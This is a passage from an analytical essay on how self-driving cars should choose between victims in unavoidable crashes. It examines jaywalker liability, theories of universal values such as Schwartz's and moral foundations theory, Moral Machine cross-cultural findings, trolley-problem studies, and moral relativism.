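The usual penalty for crossing on red is a small fine. A car that let someone die for crossing on red would in effect impose a death sentence for the same offence. Nobody earns death that way, so an appeal to fairness as proportionality, the idea that people should get what their conduct has earned, would not support the view that rule-breakers deserve less protection.

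On the claim reading, the death is not a penalty, since someone will be hurt whatever the car does. This leaves open how much harm a lawful person should accept to spare a rule-breaker a greater one. Kauppinen, following the American philosopher Jeff McMahan, treats liability as a matter of degree. He imagines a careful driver whose car goes out of control towards a pedestrian. The pedestrian can save herself by blowing up the car, which would kill the driver, or by diverting it into a tree, in which case the driver would lose a leg and she would lose a finger. Kauppinen thinks she should divert it. By the same reasoning, a car should swerve to avoid killing a jaywalker if swerving would only bruise a person crossing on green.

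D'Amato and colleagues rule this out because they count any collision, however light, as a harm. That makes their rule easier to program, but most drivers in Bergmann and colleagues' study were less strict and steered onto the pavement to save more people.

A utilitarian values a jaywalker's life as much as anyone else's, so she would favor protecting law-abiding people first only if doing so had better effects. People might take fewer risks if they knew that cars would not protect them at the expense of others, but this deterrent is probably tiny. Suppose that one illegal crossing in ten million ends in a collision, and that one in a thousand of those collisions involves a choice between the jaywalker and someone else. Always choosing against the jaywalker would then add at most one in ten billion to the risk of crossing, which people who already ignore a risk of one in ten million will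 not notice.

A utilitarian has a reason not to penalise people for being careful, since penalties would discourage care. D'Amato and colleagues cite the philosopher Patrick Lin's example of a car that minimises injury by hitting a cyclist with a helmet instead of one without, because the cyclist with the helmet is more likely to survive. Cyclists who knew this would have less reason to wear helmets. But this doesn't justify braking less hard for jaywalkers, which would kill more people and deter almost nobody from jaywalking.

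### A child, a missing crossing and a misread signal

Suppose a six-year-old chases a ball into the road on red while an adult is crossing legally in the next lane. Under Tang and colleagues' rule, which makes no exception for children, the car should be more likely to hit the child. But a six-year-old may not understand the danger, and so would not be liable on Kauppinen's account. The main survey evidence for the principle is also about a child, a little girl crossing on red. Unless she was old enough to understand the signal, the best argument for the principle does not apply to her.

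On the desert reading, the child's mistake would count as an offence. On the claim reading, the child and the adult have equally strong claims, so the car should brake as hard as it can for the child but not swerve into the adult.

Cautious driving can prevent many such cases. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) considers a car approaching pedestrians on a sidewalk 25 metres ahead, some of whom may cross where there is no crosswalk. The planner's rule against hitting pedestrians measures a violation by the square of the impact speed, even if the pedestrian crossed in the wrong place. One option is to brake at 4.5 m/s² before anyone steps out. At that rate, a car travelling at 54 km/h stops within the 25 metres.

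In another case, a woman lives opposite a bus stop on a main road, and the nearest crossing is two kilometres away. She crosses illegally every morning. She knows the risk and chooses to take it, but walking to the crossing and back would take nearly an hour, so she is only slightly responsible, and the planners who built no closer crossing are arguably more so. If such roads are common in poorer countries, the tolerance of illegal crossing that Awad and colleagues found there may partly be a sound judgement about who is at fault. A car with a good map could measure the distance to the nearest crossing, but it could not tell that someone had run into the road to escape an attacker.

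Even where the law does reflect responsibility, the car has to detect who is breaking it. Suppose 5 percent of pedestrians cross on red and the car misreads the pedestrian signal 2 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 pedestrians, it will correctly identify 49 of the 50 rule-breakers but also misclassify 19 of the 950 crossing legally. So 19 of the 68 people it classifies as rule-breakers, about 28 percent, will be crossing legally.

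The errors may also occur when the car itself is at fault. A car that mistakes its own red light for green will drive onto the crossing and may infer that the people there are crossing on red. On the desert reading, it would then give less protection to the people it is wrongly endangering.

Kauppinen doubts that present or near-future cars can apply his account, because they cannot detect the cues people use to recognise recklessness. He sees this as a reason to restrict self-driving cars where they mix with many pedestrians and human drivers, though it must be weighed against the lives the cars would save. Better image recognition may help, but a car's cameras will not show the misleading sign that the marathon runners passed several streets earlier.

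The desert reading fails in all three cases because it gives less protection to people who are not at fault. The claim reading can be kept if it is limited to a rule that a car owes everyone the same care and may not save the person in its path by shifting a serious danger onto someone else. The car can follow this rule without judging anyone's conduct. But if a lawful pedestrian is straight ahead and a reckless adult is in the next lane, the car will stay on course and hit the pedestrian, who did nothing wrong. Many people would find this hard to accept.

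## Do theories of universal human values support these principles?

Surveys about crashes record what people say a car should do when it has to hit somebody. Two of Tang and colleagues' four sources, Schwartz's theory of basic values and moral foundations theory, describe what people care about in every area of life. If people everywhere share a few basic values, they might accept rules derived from them even where they disagree about particular crashes. But someone still has to derive those rules, and the values alone may not provide enough guidance.

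### Schwartz's ten values

In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz defines a value as a desirable goal that guides a person's life across many situations. This makes values more abstract than norms, which usually concern specific actions. Helpfulness is a value, and stopping at red lights is a norm. Schwartz derives ten values from three requirements of human life everywhere: meeting biological needs, coordinating with other people, and keeping groups alive.

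*Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) compared how people in 63 nations rank the ten values. Respondents rated items such as "equality" and "obedient" as guiding principles in their own lives, from −1 (opposed to my principles) to 7 (of supreme importance). The table shows the average ratings in representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, adjusted for national differences in how people use the scale.

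| Value | Central goal | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | the welfare of people one is often in contact with | 4.72 |
| Self-direction | independent thought and action | 4.42 |
| Universalism | tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | 4.42 |
| Security | safety and stability of society, relationships and self | 4.38 |
| Conformity | restraint of impulses that might harm others or break social norms | 4.19 |
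| Achievement | personal success by social standards | 3.85 |
| Hedonism | pleasure | 3.73 |
| Stimulation | excitement and novelty | 3.08 |
| Tradition | respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | 2.85 |
| Power | status and control over people and resources | 2.35 |

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with similar motives next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Power and achievement are adjacent because success and status tend to come together. They lie opposite benevolence and universalism because someone who puts their own success first often fails to help others. Self-direction and stimulation lie opposite security, conformity and tradition.

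To test this structure, researchers plot the survey items as points on a map, placing items close together if people rate them similarly. They then check whether the values appear in the predicted order around the circle. Schwartz reports evidence for the structure from 67 nations. Researchers in 18 countries also added items they thought the survey had missed, and all fitted into the existing ten values.

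The boundaries between neighbouring values are less certain. Knoppen (2009), in *Schwartz's Theory of Human Values*, notes that researchers who used a stricter statistical method in early tests had trouble telling the ten values apart, though she doubts that the values themselves are the cause. Schwartz (2012) and his colleagues later divided the same circle into 19 narrower values.

### A similar order in most countries

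Schwartz and Bardi correlated each nation's ratings with the average of the others. A correlation of 1 would mean the ratings rose and fell together exactly. Among the 13 nations in the table, the correlations averaged 0.92 and ranged from 0.80 in Chile to 0.97 among white South Africans. They repeated the comparison with about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations, where the correlations averaged 0.90, and about 19,000 students in 54 nations, where they averaged 0.91.

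They tentatively suggest that the order reflects what societies need to function. Families and other close groups would fall apart without cooperation, so parents everywhere teach children to be helpful, honest and loyal. Power comes last because people who pursue it often do so at others' expense.

The main exceptions were in Africa. In every sample of Black African teachers and students, conformity ranked first and self-direction unusually low. Student samples from six African nations had an average correlation of only 0.73 with the worldwide ranking. Answers in some of these samples, including those from Uganda and Nigeria, were less reliable, which may explain part of the difference.

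Societies can also have different priorities even when their values correlate highly with the average. Teachers in Singapore and students in the United States each had a correlation of 0.89 with the average for their group. But the Singaporean teachers ranked security first and self-direction fifth, while the American students ranked achievement and hedonism just behind benevolence. In the terms used earlier for moral principles, most societies' value priorities agree in direction but differ in strength.

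### What the values imply in a crash

*Responsible Autonomy* (Dignum, 2017) applies Schwartz's values to self-driving cars. It suggests that people who prioritize hedonism will tend to protect the passenger, and that benevolence can lead people to protect pedestrians. The second suggestion fits the everyday meaning of benevolence better than Schwartz's. In his theory, benevolence concerns people one knows, so a mother who values it highly has a reason to want the car to protect her children in the back seat. Concern for unknown pedestrians belongs to universalism, which people rate slightly lower. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that universalism can threaten solidarity within a group when groups are in conflict.

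Universalism gives some support to equal treatment, since its items include equality and social justice. It gives less support to the principle that people come before animals. Its items also include unity with nature and protecting the environment, so someone who values universalism has a reason to care about both the cyclist and the dog, and the definition doesn't rank the cyclist first.

Valuing conformity does not by itself support protecting people who obey the traffic rules, because the survey measures how much people value obedience in their own lives. Someone who values it has a reason to wait for the green light, but to conclude that the car should hit the person who didn't wait, she also needs a belief about what rule-breakers are owed. The evidence across countries shows no sign of a simple connection either. If valuing conformity led people to favour lawful pedestrians, the preference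 should be strong in countries such as Uganda and Nigeria, but Awad and colleagues found that it tended to be weaker where incomes were lower and the rule of law was less secure. This comparison is only suggestive, since the two studies used different samples, about two decades apart.

Dignum gives an example in which the same value leads to three different answers, depending on the ethical theory applied. In it, a driving system gives priority to conservation, Schwartz's name for the group of values formed by security, conformity and tradition. If the system reasons about consequences, it saves the largest number of people. If it follows duties, it considers traffic law and perhaps human rights. If it imitates a virtuous person, it does nothing, because such a person would not deliberately do harm.

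Values may still influence moral opinions. In the European Social Survey of 2002–3, more than 35,000 people answered a values questionnaire and a question about gay people's freedom to live as they wish. Support for this freedom was higher among those who valued universalism and hedonism, and lower among those who valued tradition and conformity, as Schwartz had expected. But these are tendencies in a large population, and many people who value tradition also support gay people's freedom. A value could guide a car's decisions only if it determined what the car should do in individual cases.

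### Five moral foundations

Moral foundations theory is more relevant because it concerns moral judgement specifically. The American psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed it from anthropological work that divided morality into concerns about autonomy, community and divinity. According to *Culture and morality*, a 2025 editorial, Haidt subdivided these three into five foundations. In the theory, each foundation is a set of related intuitions that evolved in humans and that each culture develops in its own way.

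The middle column below gives examples of the concerns that researchers use to measure each foundation, as listed in *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* (Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021). The last column applies each concern to a crash. This application is not part of the theory.

| Foundation | Examples of the concern | Whom it might favour in a crash |
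|---|---|---|
| Care | someone suffers; someone is cruel | potential victims on every path |
| Fairness | some people are treated differently; someone is denied their rights | nobody because of age or gender; perhaps those with the right of way |
| Loyalty | someone betrays their group | the owner's family in the car |
| Authority | someone disrespects authority or creates disorder | people obeying the signals |
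| Purity | someone does something disgusting or indecent | nobody in particular |

Tang and colleagues use only the fairness row of this table, which they cite in support of equal treatment. They do not mention loyalty, which would support a principle that a car should put its own passengers first. If a foundation's presence across cultures were enough to justify a rule, loyalty would justify this one. Tang and colleagues may have good reasons to leave loyalty out, but those reasons do not come from moral foundations theory. European type-approval rules, for instance, forbid ranking people outside the car below its passengers.

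Care does not clearly support putting people before animals, because the original questionnaire measures it partly by whether respondents agree that hurting a defenceless animal is one of the worst things a person could do.

This theory is also odd evidence of consensus, since it is best known for explaining disagreement. American liberals base their moral judgements mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and purity. On this account, the two sides have similar foundations available but still reach opposite conclusions on many political questions.

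### Two kinds of fairness

In *Morality beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Atari, Graham and colleagues, including Haidt, revised the theory using data from 25 populations. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, which describes most participants in earlier psychology studies. The original questionnaire had also worked less well in some groups than in others, so researchers could not safely compare the average scores of, say, Americans and Iranians.

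The revision divides fairness into equality, the concern that people should receive equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality, the concern that people should get what their efforts or conduct have earned. Care, loyalty, authority and purity remain, making six foundations. Atari and colleagues developed a new questionnaire to measure all six in three studies, the first with 3,360 people in five populations.

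Other researchers had drawn a similar distinction. In *All Things Being Equal*, Skurka, Jarman-Miller and colleagues (2019) tested proportionality and equity as possible additions to the original five foundations, using two halves of a national sample of 2,998 American adults. Both differed from the existing foundations. *The immorality of too much money*, a study of attitudes to wealth in 20 nations, predicted that people who care about fairness as equality would be more likely to find excessive wealth immoral, and that people who care about fairness as proportionality would be less likely to.

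The same division affects the meta-principles. Equality supports treating people alike, while proportionality could support protecting those who obey the traffic rules, because it bases treatment on conduct. Suppose a blind man steps onto a crossing on red because its audible signal has failed, while a sighted woman in the next lane is crossing on green. Tang and colleagues' first principle forbids the car to disadvantage the man because of his physical condition. Their fourth makes the car more likely to hit him because he has broken a traffic rule, even though he broke it because he is blind. Saying that the car should be fair to both people therefore doesn't settle which principle it should follow.

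Proportionality also gives weak support, because this foundation mainly concerns rewards for work and contribution, and death is far out of proportion to jaywalking.

People within one country may also weigh the two kinds of fairness, equality and proportionality, differently. *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* reports that progressives prioritise care and especially equality, while proportionality appeals to people on both sides of politics. Some of the opposition to favouring lawful pedestrians may therefore come from people who value both kinds of fairness but put equality first.

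Tang and colleagues cite a paper about a computer-readable vocabulary of values for Schwartz's values, and a survey of research with language models for moral foundations theory, rather than the original works. The original works support their broad descriptions, since both theories claim to identify concerns found across cultures, but not their more specific claim that fairness centres on treating every individual equally. The developers of moral foundations theory had split fairness into two foundations two years earlier, and this claim describes only one of them.

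The evidence for the revised theory is also narrower than "universal" suggests. According to PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024), the researchers acknowledge that their participants were educated enough to complete online surveys, and Atari stresses how much moral judgements vary around the world. *Morality through the lens of Confucian heritage countries* raises the more basic concern that searching for common patterns may hide moral ideas specific to one culture. Schwartz partly addressed this in his survey by inviting local researchers to add missing values, though their additions still had to be items on a rating scale.

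### Morality as cooperation

A third theory, which Tang and colleagues do not use, relies on descriptions of how people live, not on questionnaires. The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry argues that moral rules exist because they help people solve recurrent problems of cooperation. He predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly, and respecting what others already possess.

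Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested the prediction in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019). They searched ethnographies of 60 societies for passages about ethics and recorded whether each passage presented one of the seven behaviours as good or bad. Of the 962 judgements, 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk islands in Micronesia, where openly stealing from others could earn admiration as a sign of dominance. Most of the behaviours appeared in most of the societies, in every region of the world.

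In *Moral universals* (2024), Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the work to 256 societies. Coding so many ethnographies by hand would have taken too long, so they built a dictionary of words associated with the seven behaviours and had a computer count them. They checked the counts against the earlier hand coding and again found most of the seven in most societies, with minor differences between regions and between ways of making a living.

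The agreement in the first study is impressive, but both studies have limits. Outsiders wrote many of the ethnographies and may have noticed the morals they expected to find. The researchers also looked only for the seven behaviours in their theory, so they could not tell how much of each society's morality lay outside it. The larger study covers more but in less detail, because a word count can show that a passage on morals mentions courage but not which acts people consider courageous.

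The first study's main limit for crashes is that it recorded only whether people approve of each behaviour by itself. Helping kin and dividing things fairly are both considered good everywhere, but a father whose car must hit either his own son or two strangers has to choose between helping kin and being fair. Curry and his colleagues accept that societies rank the seven behaviours differently. Respect for possession might support a pedestrian's right to a crossing she has already stepped onto, but that stretches a rule about property a long way.

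### From care to fewer casualties

In the earlier pavement case, an empty car can stay on course and kill two pedestrians or swerve and kill one bystander. To get from the claim that people everywhere care about the welfare of others to the conclusion that the car should swerve, we need at least six more premises.

| Added premise | Why someone who cares about others might reject it |
|---|---|
| A car ought to act on the values that people hold. | Widely held values can be mistaken, and a value that suits a friend may not suit a machine. |
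| Strangers count, and count equally. | Benevolence, as Schwartz defines it, concerns people one knows. |
| Deaths of different people add up, so two are worse than one. | Taurek denied that anyone suffers the total. |
| The car may kill one person to prevent more deaths. | The bystander may have a right that others' needs do not override. |
| No other value outweighs the difference in numbers. | People may also care about fairness, or about feeling safe on pavements. |
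| The car can tell which path will kill fewer people. | Its sensors may miscount, or the bystander may have time to jump clear. |

People who all care about others can still disagree about what the car should do. Without the premise about adding up deaths, care is a reason to avoid both paths but not a way to choose between them. Someone who accepts that premise but rejects the next one will want the car to stay on course. If the bystander is the owner's daughter, benevolence in Schwartz's sense gives the owner a reason to want the same, even if the owner accepts that two deaths are worse than one.

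Utilitarianism supplies most of the missing premises, since it counts strangers equally, adds up their losses and includes no separate right that would protect the bystander. But the argument then depends on a theory that is much more controversial than the claim that people care about one another.

The argument for equal treatment has fewer steps. If people value equality, and cars ought to act on what people value, then a car should not choose between people by gender unless gender is a relevant difference or something more important is at stake. Hardly anyone thinks gender is relevant, so the argument is fairly secure there. But supporters of the fair innings argument would say that age is a relevant difference.

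The premise that cars ought to act on people's values is easy to overlook. Dignum warns that what a society accepts may not be morally acceptable. But she then suggests using the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to determine what is morally acceptable, and it also measures only what people care about.

### Agreement about reasons

Vartanova and colleagues provide some of the best evidence of what people with different opinions share. In the United States, 568 people answered yes-or-no questions about moral and political issues, such as whether they favoured the death penalty for murder. They then ticked the arguments that supported their own answer, and the arguments they would expect from someone who gave the opposite answer. The arguments covered the five original moral foundations, plus liberty, violence and government overreach.

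For each opinion, the researchers calculated the share of people who thought a given kind of argument applied. They compared these shares between groups using a coefficient that equals 1 when two groups agree exactly. American liberals and conservatives scored 0.93. In samples of this size, random error would be expected to lower the score to 0.94 even for groups that agreed perfectly.

The researchers repeated the survey with 903 people in the United Kingdom, 223 in Israel and 294 in Brazil, and compared all four countries on the 27 questions they had in common. Agreement between pairs of countries ranged from 0.85 to 0.92, where perfect agreement would give about 0.95 to 0.97. In the United States, people on opposite sides of an issue also largely agreed about which arguments applied (0.82, against 0.85 for perfect agreement). They agreed much less in Brazil (0.53, against 0.72).

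Vartanova and colleagues conclude that people disagree mainly about which justifications matter most. They caution that four countries are too few to establish a universal pattern, and that giving people a list of arguments may have suggested some they would not have thought of. The questions were also about public policy, and people might agree less about a case as unfamiliar as a self-driving car choosing between victims.

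Research on everyday behaviour fits the same account. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) asked 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 norms for ordinary situations, such as how to behave in an office or a park. The moral foundations that each society prioritised helped to explain its norms. Societies that put more weight on care and liberty than on purity were more permissive in general but stricter about behaviour with bad consequences for others.

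People may therefore agree about which considerations matter in a crash but disagree about what the car should do. For example, people who disagree about whether a car should swerve onto the pavement to avoid killing two people can all see that the bystander's safety counts against swerving and that two deaths are worse than one. This agreement gives designers a reasonable list of what to consider, but to program the car they also need to know how much weight to give each consideration, which the theories don't specify.

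## How far do cultures disagree, and what follows from it?

The Moral Machine offers the widest comparison of how heavily people in different countries weigh each consideration in a crash. The website identified each user's country from their internet address, so Awad and colleagues could calculate the nine average marginal component effects (AMCEs) separately for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They then looked for groups of countries with similar results.

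### Three groups of countries

They first standardised the scores. For each factor, they took a country's effect, subtracted the average for all countries, and divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the countries are spread. A country with a score of 0 is average, and one with a score of −1.5 is one and a half standard deviations below average.

The nine scores then work like coordinates, and the distance between two countries is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their scores. If two countries differ by 1 on age and by 2 on status but match on everything else, the distance is √(1 + 4), or about 2.2. The computer starts with 130 separate countries and keeps merging the most similar groups until they form a single tree.

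This tree had three large branches. The Western branch contains North America and many European countries with Protestant, Catholic or Orthodox traditions. The Eastern branch contains Japan and Taiwan, as well as Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern branch is mostly Latin America, but it also includes France and some territories with French influence.

| Preference for sparing | How the groups differ |
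|---|---|
| the young over the elderly | much weaker in the Eastern group, much stronger in the Southern |
| people of higher status over people of lower status | much weaker in the Eastern group, much stronger in the Southern |
| humans over pets | much weaker in the Southern group |
| women over men | stronger in the Southern group |
| the fit over the less fit | stronger in the Southern group |
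| people crossing legally over people crossing illegally | about the same in all three |
| pedestrians over passengers | about the same in all three |

The standardised scores in this table only compare countries with one another, so a country with a low score can still share the majority view. The table therefore doesn't show that people in the Eastern group want cars to save the elderly. For example, if the average AMCE for age across countries is 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.10, a country with an AMCE of 0.30 gets a score of −1.5. That looks like strong dissent, but its users would still have spared the young in 65 percent of choices.

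Standardising also makes small differences look as large as big ones. If the average AMCE for pedestrians over passengers were 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.02, a country at 0.13 would score +1.5. Its users would have spared pedestrians in 56.5 percent of choices instead of 55 percent. That 1.5-point gap would count equally in the grouping with the 7.5-point gap on age, where the share fell from 72.5 percent to 65. So the three groups show which countries resemble each other, but they are a poor guide to how much people in them would disagree about what a real car should do.

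A method like this will sort any set of countries into groups, even if they vary smoothly with no natural divisions. Awad and colleagues describe their three groups as fairly robust, and they have evidence beyond the match with earlier cultural groupings that the pattern isn't an accident. The same groups appeared among users who looked only at the pictures, so the translations probably did not create them. Spain was also placed next to Portugal in the Western group rather than with the Spanish-speaking countries of Latin America.

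### What goes with the differences

Awad and colleagues also measured how far each country's moral preferences were from those of the United States, and compared this with a measure of cultural distance based on the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion survey. The rank correlation was 0.49, where 1 would mean that both measures put the countries in the same order. This is a substantial link, but cultural distance accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the countries' ranks (0.49 squared is 0.24). Two countries that are equally far from the United States can also be very different from each other.

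Users in individualistic countries, which stress the distinct value of each person, had a stronger preference for saving the larger group. Users in collectivist countries, which stress respect for older members of the community, had a weaker preference for saving the young. Awad and colleagues think this split could be a serious obstacle to universal rules, because the preferences for saving more people and for saving the young are arguably the two that matter most to policymakers.

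Users in countries with greater economic inequality also treated rich and poor characters less equally. Living with inequality may shape people's moral preferences, or a society's attitude to equality may affect both its economy and its people's answers. Either way, a car that copied national preferences would protect poor people least in the countries where they are already worst off. Similarly, users in nearly all countries favoured women, but more strongly where women's health and survival were better.

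These are correlations between countries, as is the link with the rule of law. They do not show that individualists care more about saving the greater number of people than others in the same country do. Countries also share religions, languages and histories, so 130 countries provide far fewer than 130 independent tests. However, the results held when Awad and colleagues controlled for several other factors.

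### The trolley problem in 42 countries

The Moral Machine website also had a "Classic" mode, which showed three versions of the trolley problem and no self-driving cars. Two were the switch and footbridge cases. In the third, called Loop, the side track rejoins the main one, and the five are saved only because the trolley hits the one worker on the side track and stops. Unlike in the footbridge case, nobody has to push him. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 people, with at least 200 from each country.

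On average across countries, 81 percent of participants would sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72 percent in Loop and 51 percent in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries, making it one of the best-supported regularities in the study of moral judgement. The Footbridge figure is high, given that most people once rejected that sacrifice. Awad and colleagues cite research finding that acceptance of such sacrifices has risen for decades, to between 45 and 60 percent among people born after 1990.

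The strength of the preferences varied between countries, more for some comparisons than for others. Random error shrinks as samples grow, so differences that remain between countries with large samples are probably real. Among those countries, the gap between Switch and Loop was nearly the same, but the gap between Loop and Footbridge still varied. This suggests that culture strongly influences how people judge the push in Footbridge.

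Earlier researchers often compared Americans with Chinese or Japanese people and concluded that people in the East accept fewer sacrifices. Awad and colleagues found the same difference but think these comparisons exaggerate it, because Americans are among the most willing to sacrifice in the West, while the Chinese and Japanese are among the least willing in the East.

The researchers found a closer link with relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. Where it was higher, people were more willing to sacrifice one person to save five. The correlations were 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge, and the link remained after controlling for individualism, national income and religiosity. In experiments, people trusted someone less if that person endorsed such sacrifices. The proposed explanation is that losing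 a friend's trust is worse where friends are hard to replace, so people there may avoid saying, or even thinking, that the sacrifice is right.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The experiments on trust took place only in Western societies with high relational mobility. One could also predict the opposite result, since people who compete for new friends have a reason to look trustworthy. The correlation came mainly from a few Asian countries, and the confidence interval for Loop in those countries ran from 0.05 to 0.98. About a third of all participants were young men with a college education.

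A small experiment fits the idea that people consider what others will think. Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, asked English and Chinese participants how likely they were to act in the switch and footbridge cases, and how many people out of 100 would find the action acceptable. Both groups were more willing to act in the switch case, and both expected others to accept the action more than they were willing to take it themselves. The Chinese participants were less likely to pull the switch and showed a larger gap between their own willingness and the acceptance they expected from others. Jiang and Harvey conclude that other people's opinions influenced the Chinese participants more. If so, part of the difference between countries is a difference in social pressure, which a car does not face.

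### Which distinctions people share

The order of the trolley cases does not show why people dislike the push. In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022), Bago, Kovacs and colleagues repeated an American experiment in 45 countries to test two possible reasons. One is personal force, meaning that the agent moves the victim with their own muscles. The other is intention, meaning that the agent uses the victim's death as a means to save the others rather than only foreseeing it as a side effect.

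Personal force made the sacrifice less acceptable in the Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries. In the American experiment, the effect of force had also depended on intention. Bago and colleagues found this again in the United States and the Western group, but in the Eastern and Southern groups the result depended on which participants they excluded. They call the evidence from those two groups inconclusive, so it does not show that people there reason differently.

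They also found no strong link between individualism and people's judgements, although the Moral Machine team had linked individualism to a stronger preference for saving more lives. The two findings are compatible because the tasks differ. Moral Machine users choose between two crashes when a car must have one of them, while trolley participants decide whether a person may kill somebody who is often not otherwise in danger.

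Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser (2016), in *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments*, compared 327 Russians with 332 people from the United States, Britain and Canada. Everyone rated 30 sacrifices from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). In general, both groups judged harm worse when it resulted from an action rather than an omission, was a means rather than a side effect, or involved physical contact. But in one pair of cases about a ship, Westerners judged the action clearly worse than the omission, while Russians' ratings of the two did not differ significantly.

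Western men gave the sacrifices an average rating of 4.44 and Russian men 3.98, while the averages for Western and Russian women, 3.89 and 3.72, did not differ significantly. Arutyunova and colleagues conclude that culture affects men's judgements but not women's. Their figures don't establish this, because the direct test of whether the cultural gap was larger among men was not significant. It is also uncertain whether there is a general gap between Russians and Westerners. Awad and colleagues report that a larger comparison of Russians and Americans did not reproduce it, but Arutyunova and colleagues cite figures for the classic trolley case in which 81 percent of Americans, 63 percent of Russians and 52 percent of Chinese accepted the sacrifice.

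Almost all these participants had internet access and could read an online survey. Studies of small rural societies have produced less consistent results. The review article *Beyond Trolleyology* describes Indigenous people in the Yalimo valley in Papua, Indonesia, who were less inclined than Canadians to sacrifice one person for several. Yet *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of such sacrifices in a farming population in Nicaragua. Arutyunova and colleagues cite research with a rural Mayan population who judged harmful actions no worse than harmful omissions. Someone with that view has no reason to prefer that a car stay in its lane just because staying is an omission.

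### Drivers and pedestrians in Britain and Japan

Trolley studies leave out the people inside the vehicle. Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, asked 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan to choose among four programs for driverless cars: always save the larger number of people, always save pedestrians, always save the car's occupants, or decide at random. When they asked which program all cars should have, 55.3 percent of the British participants chose saving the larger number, while 54.6 percent of those in Japan chose saving pedestrians.

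If a car with four occupants can avoid one pedestrian only by driving into a wall, most of the British participants would have it hit the pedestrian, while most of the Japanese participants would have it hit the wall. The Japanese majority's choice is closer to the German code's rule against sacrificing people who did not help create the risk.

Takaguchi and colleagues suggest that the Japanese answers may reflect communal values, recent news about elderly drivers hitting pedestrians, or lower car ownership. Only the first of these is a difference in moral values. They also cite the Moral Machine as support, but this is doubtful. They say its Eastern group favoured pedestrians more strongly, whereas the Moral Machine team found this preference about equally strong in all three groups.

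Participants within each country disagreed widely. The researchers estimated from choices between cars at different prices that 149 of the 346 Japanese participants preferred a car that saves the larger number to one that saves pedestrians. Opinions also changed easily. When British participants imagined a young relative who would often ride in the car, the share who would buy a car that saves its occupants rose from 23.4 to 57 percent. When they imagined the relative as a pedestrian, 50 percent would buy one that saves pedestrians. Japanese participants' opinions shifted in the same directions when they were asked the same two questions. Both samples came from websites for paid online work and may not represent either country.

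Takaguchi and colleagues use the results to argue for a personal ethical setting, which would let each buyer choose the car's crash program. Before hearing about any program, 74 percent of the British participants and 82 percent of the Japanese said they would probably buy a self-driving car. If the law required one program in every car, the most popular choice would attract only 47 percent of the British (saving occupants) and 60 percent of the Japanese (saving pedestrians). Because self-driving cars might prevent most crashes, the researchers think letting people buy the car they want would save more lives, even if that car does not save the larger number in a crash.

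About 77 percent of the British and 79 percent of the Japanese participants were willing to buy at least one of the three cars, which suggests that letting buyers choose a setting would raise sales. But participants were imagining a world in which all cars had the same program, and they were not asked whether they would buy a car if everyone could choose. Some might feel differently if their neighbour's car could have the occupant setting. Pedestrians would bear much of the risk of that setting without having chosen it, which is a strong reason not to leave the choice to buyers alone.

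### A different car for each country

If majorities in two countries want self-driving cars to behave differently, a manufacturer could sell a different program in each. In *The Relativistic Car*, the philosopher Thomas Pölzler (2021) examines this idea through the dispute between moral universalists and relativists. Universalists hold that one true morality applies to everyone, whatever people believe, while relativists hold that moral truth depends on a group's beliefs or practices. In the version of relativism Pölzler discusses, an action is right in a society if most people there believe it is right.

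In his main example, a car's brakes fail. It can stay on course and kill a boy who is crossing on red, or swerve and kill an adult who is crossing on green. A universalist car would make the same choice everywhere, apart from differences in local law, while a relativistic car would follow the local majority. Russia is in the Moral Machine's Western group and China is in the Eastern, so a relativistic car driving from Russia into China would start to give less weight to the boy's age at the border.

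That could reverse the car's choice. It might save the boy on one side of the border and the adult on the other, even though people on both sides favour the young and the law-abiding. The Moral Machine averages do not show where the choice would change.

This version of relativism does not support the personal ethical setting, because it makes what is right depend on the society's beliefs, not a single driver's. Universalists can accept some regional differences. For example, a universal duty to drive with due care requires lower speeds where children often play in the street, just as it requires driving on the left in Japan.

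### Arguments for and against relativism

The best-known argument for relativism starts from moral disagreement between cultures. If there is one true morality, whole cultures must be wrong about many things, and Pölzler finds it hard to believe that so many people could be so mistaken. Relativists can say instead that each culture is right by its own standards. Pölzler adds that in some recent experiments, more people thought both sides of a moral disagreement could be right than thought only one could.

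Pölzler also sees practical advantages in relativism. People may adopt self-driving cars faster if the cars behave in ways those people think are right. Universalists have to choose between utilitarianism, deontology and contractualism, with a high risk of choosing wrongly, whereas relativists only have to find out what people believe. A few countries, such as the United States, Germany and Japan, will probably build most of the cars. If they install one program worldwide, they may impose their moral views on everyone else, which Pölzler calls moral colonialism.

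The most obvious objection is that a majority may hold terrible beliefs. If most people in a country thought cars should save white people before people of colour, this version of relativism would imply that cars there ought to do so, and that a minority who opposed the rule were mistaken until they had persuaded most of the country. Pölzler prefers a qualified relativism, associated with the philosopher David Wong, in which human nature and the human condition limit what any society can make right. This view can reject the racist rule, but only by accepting that some moral claims hold everywhere.

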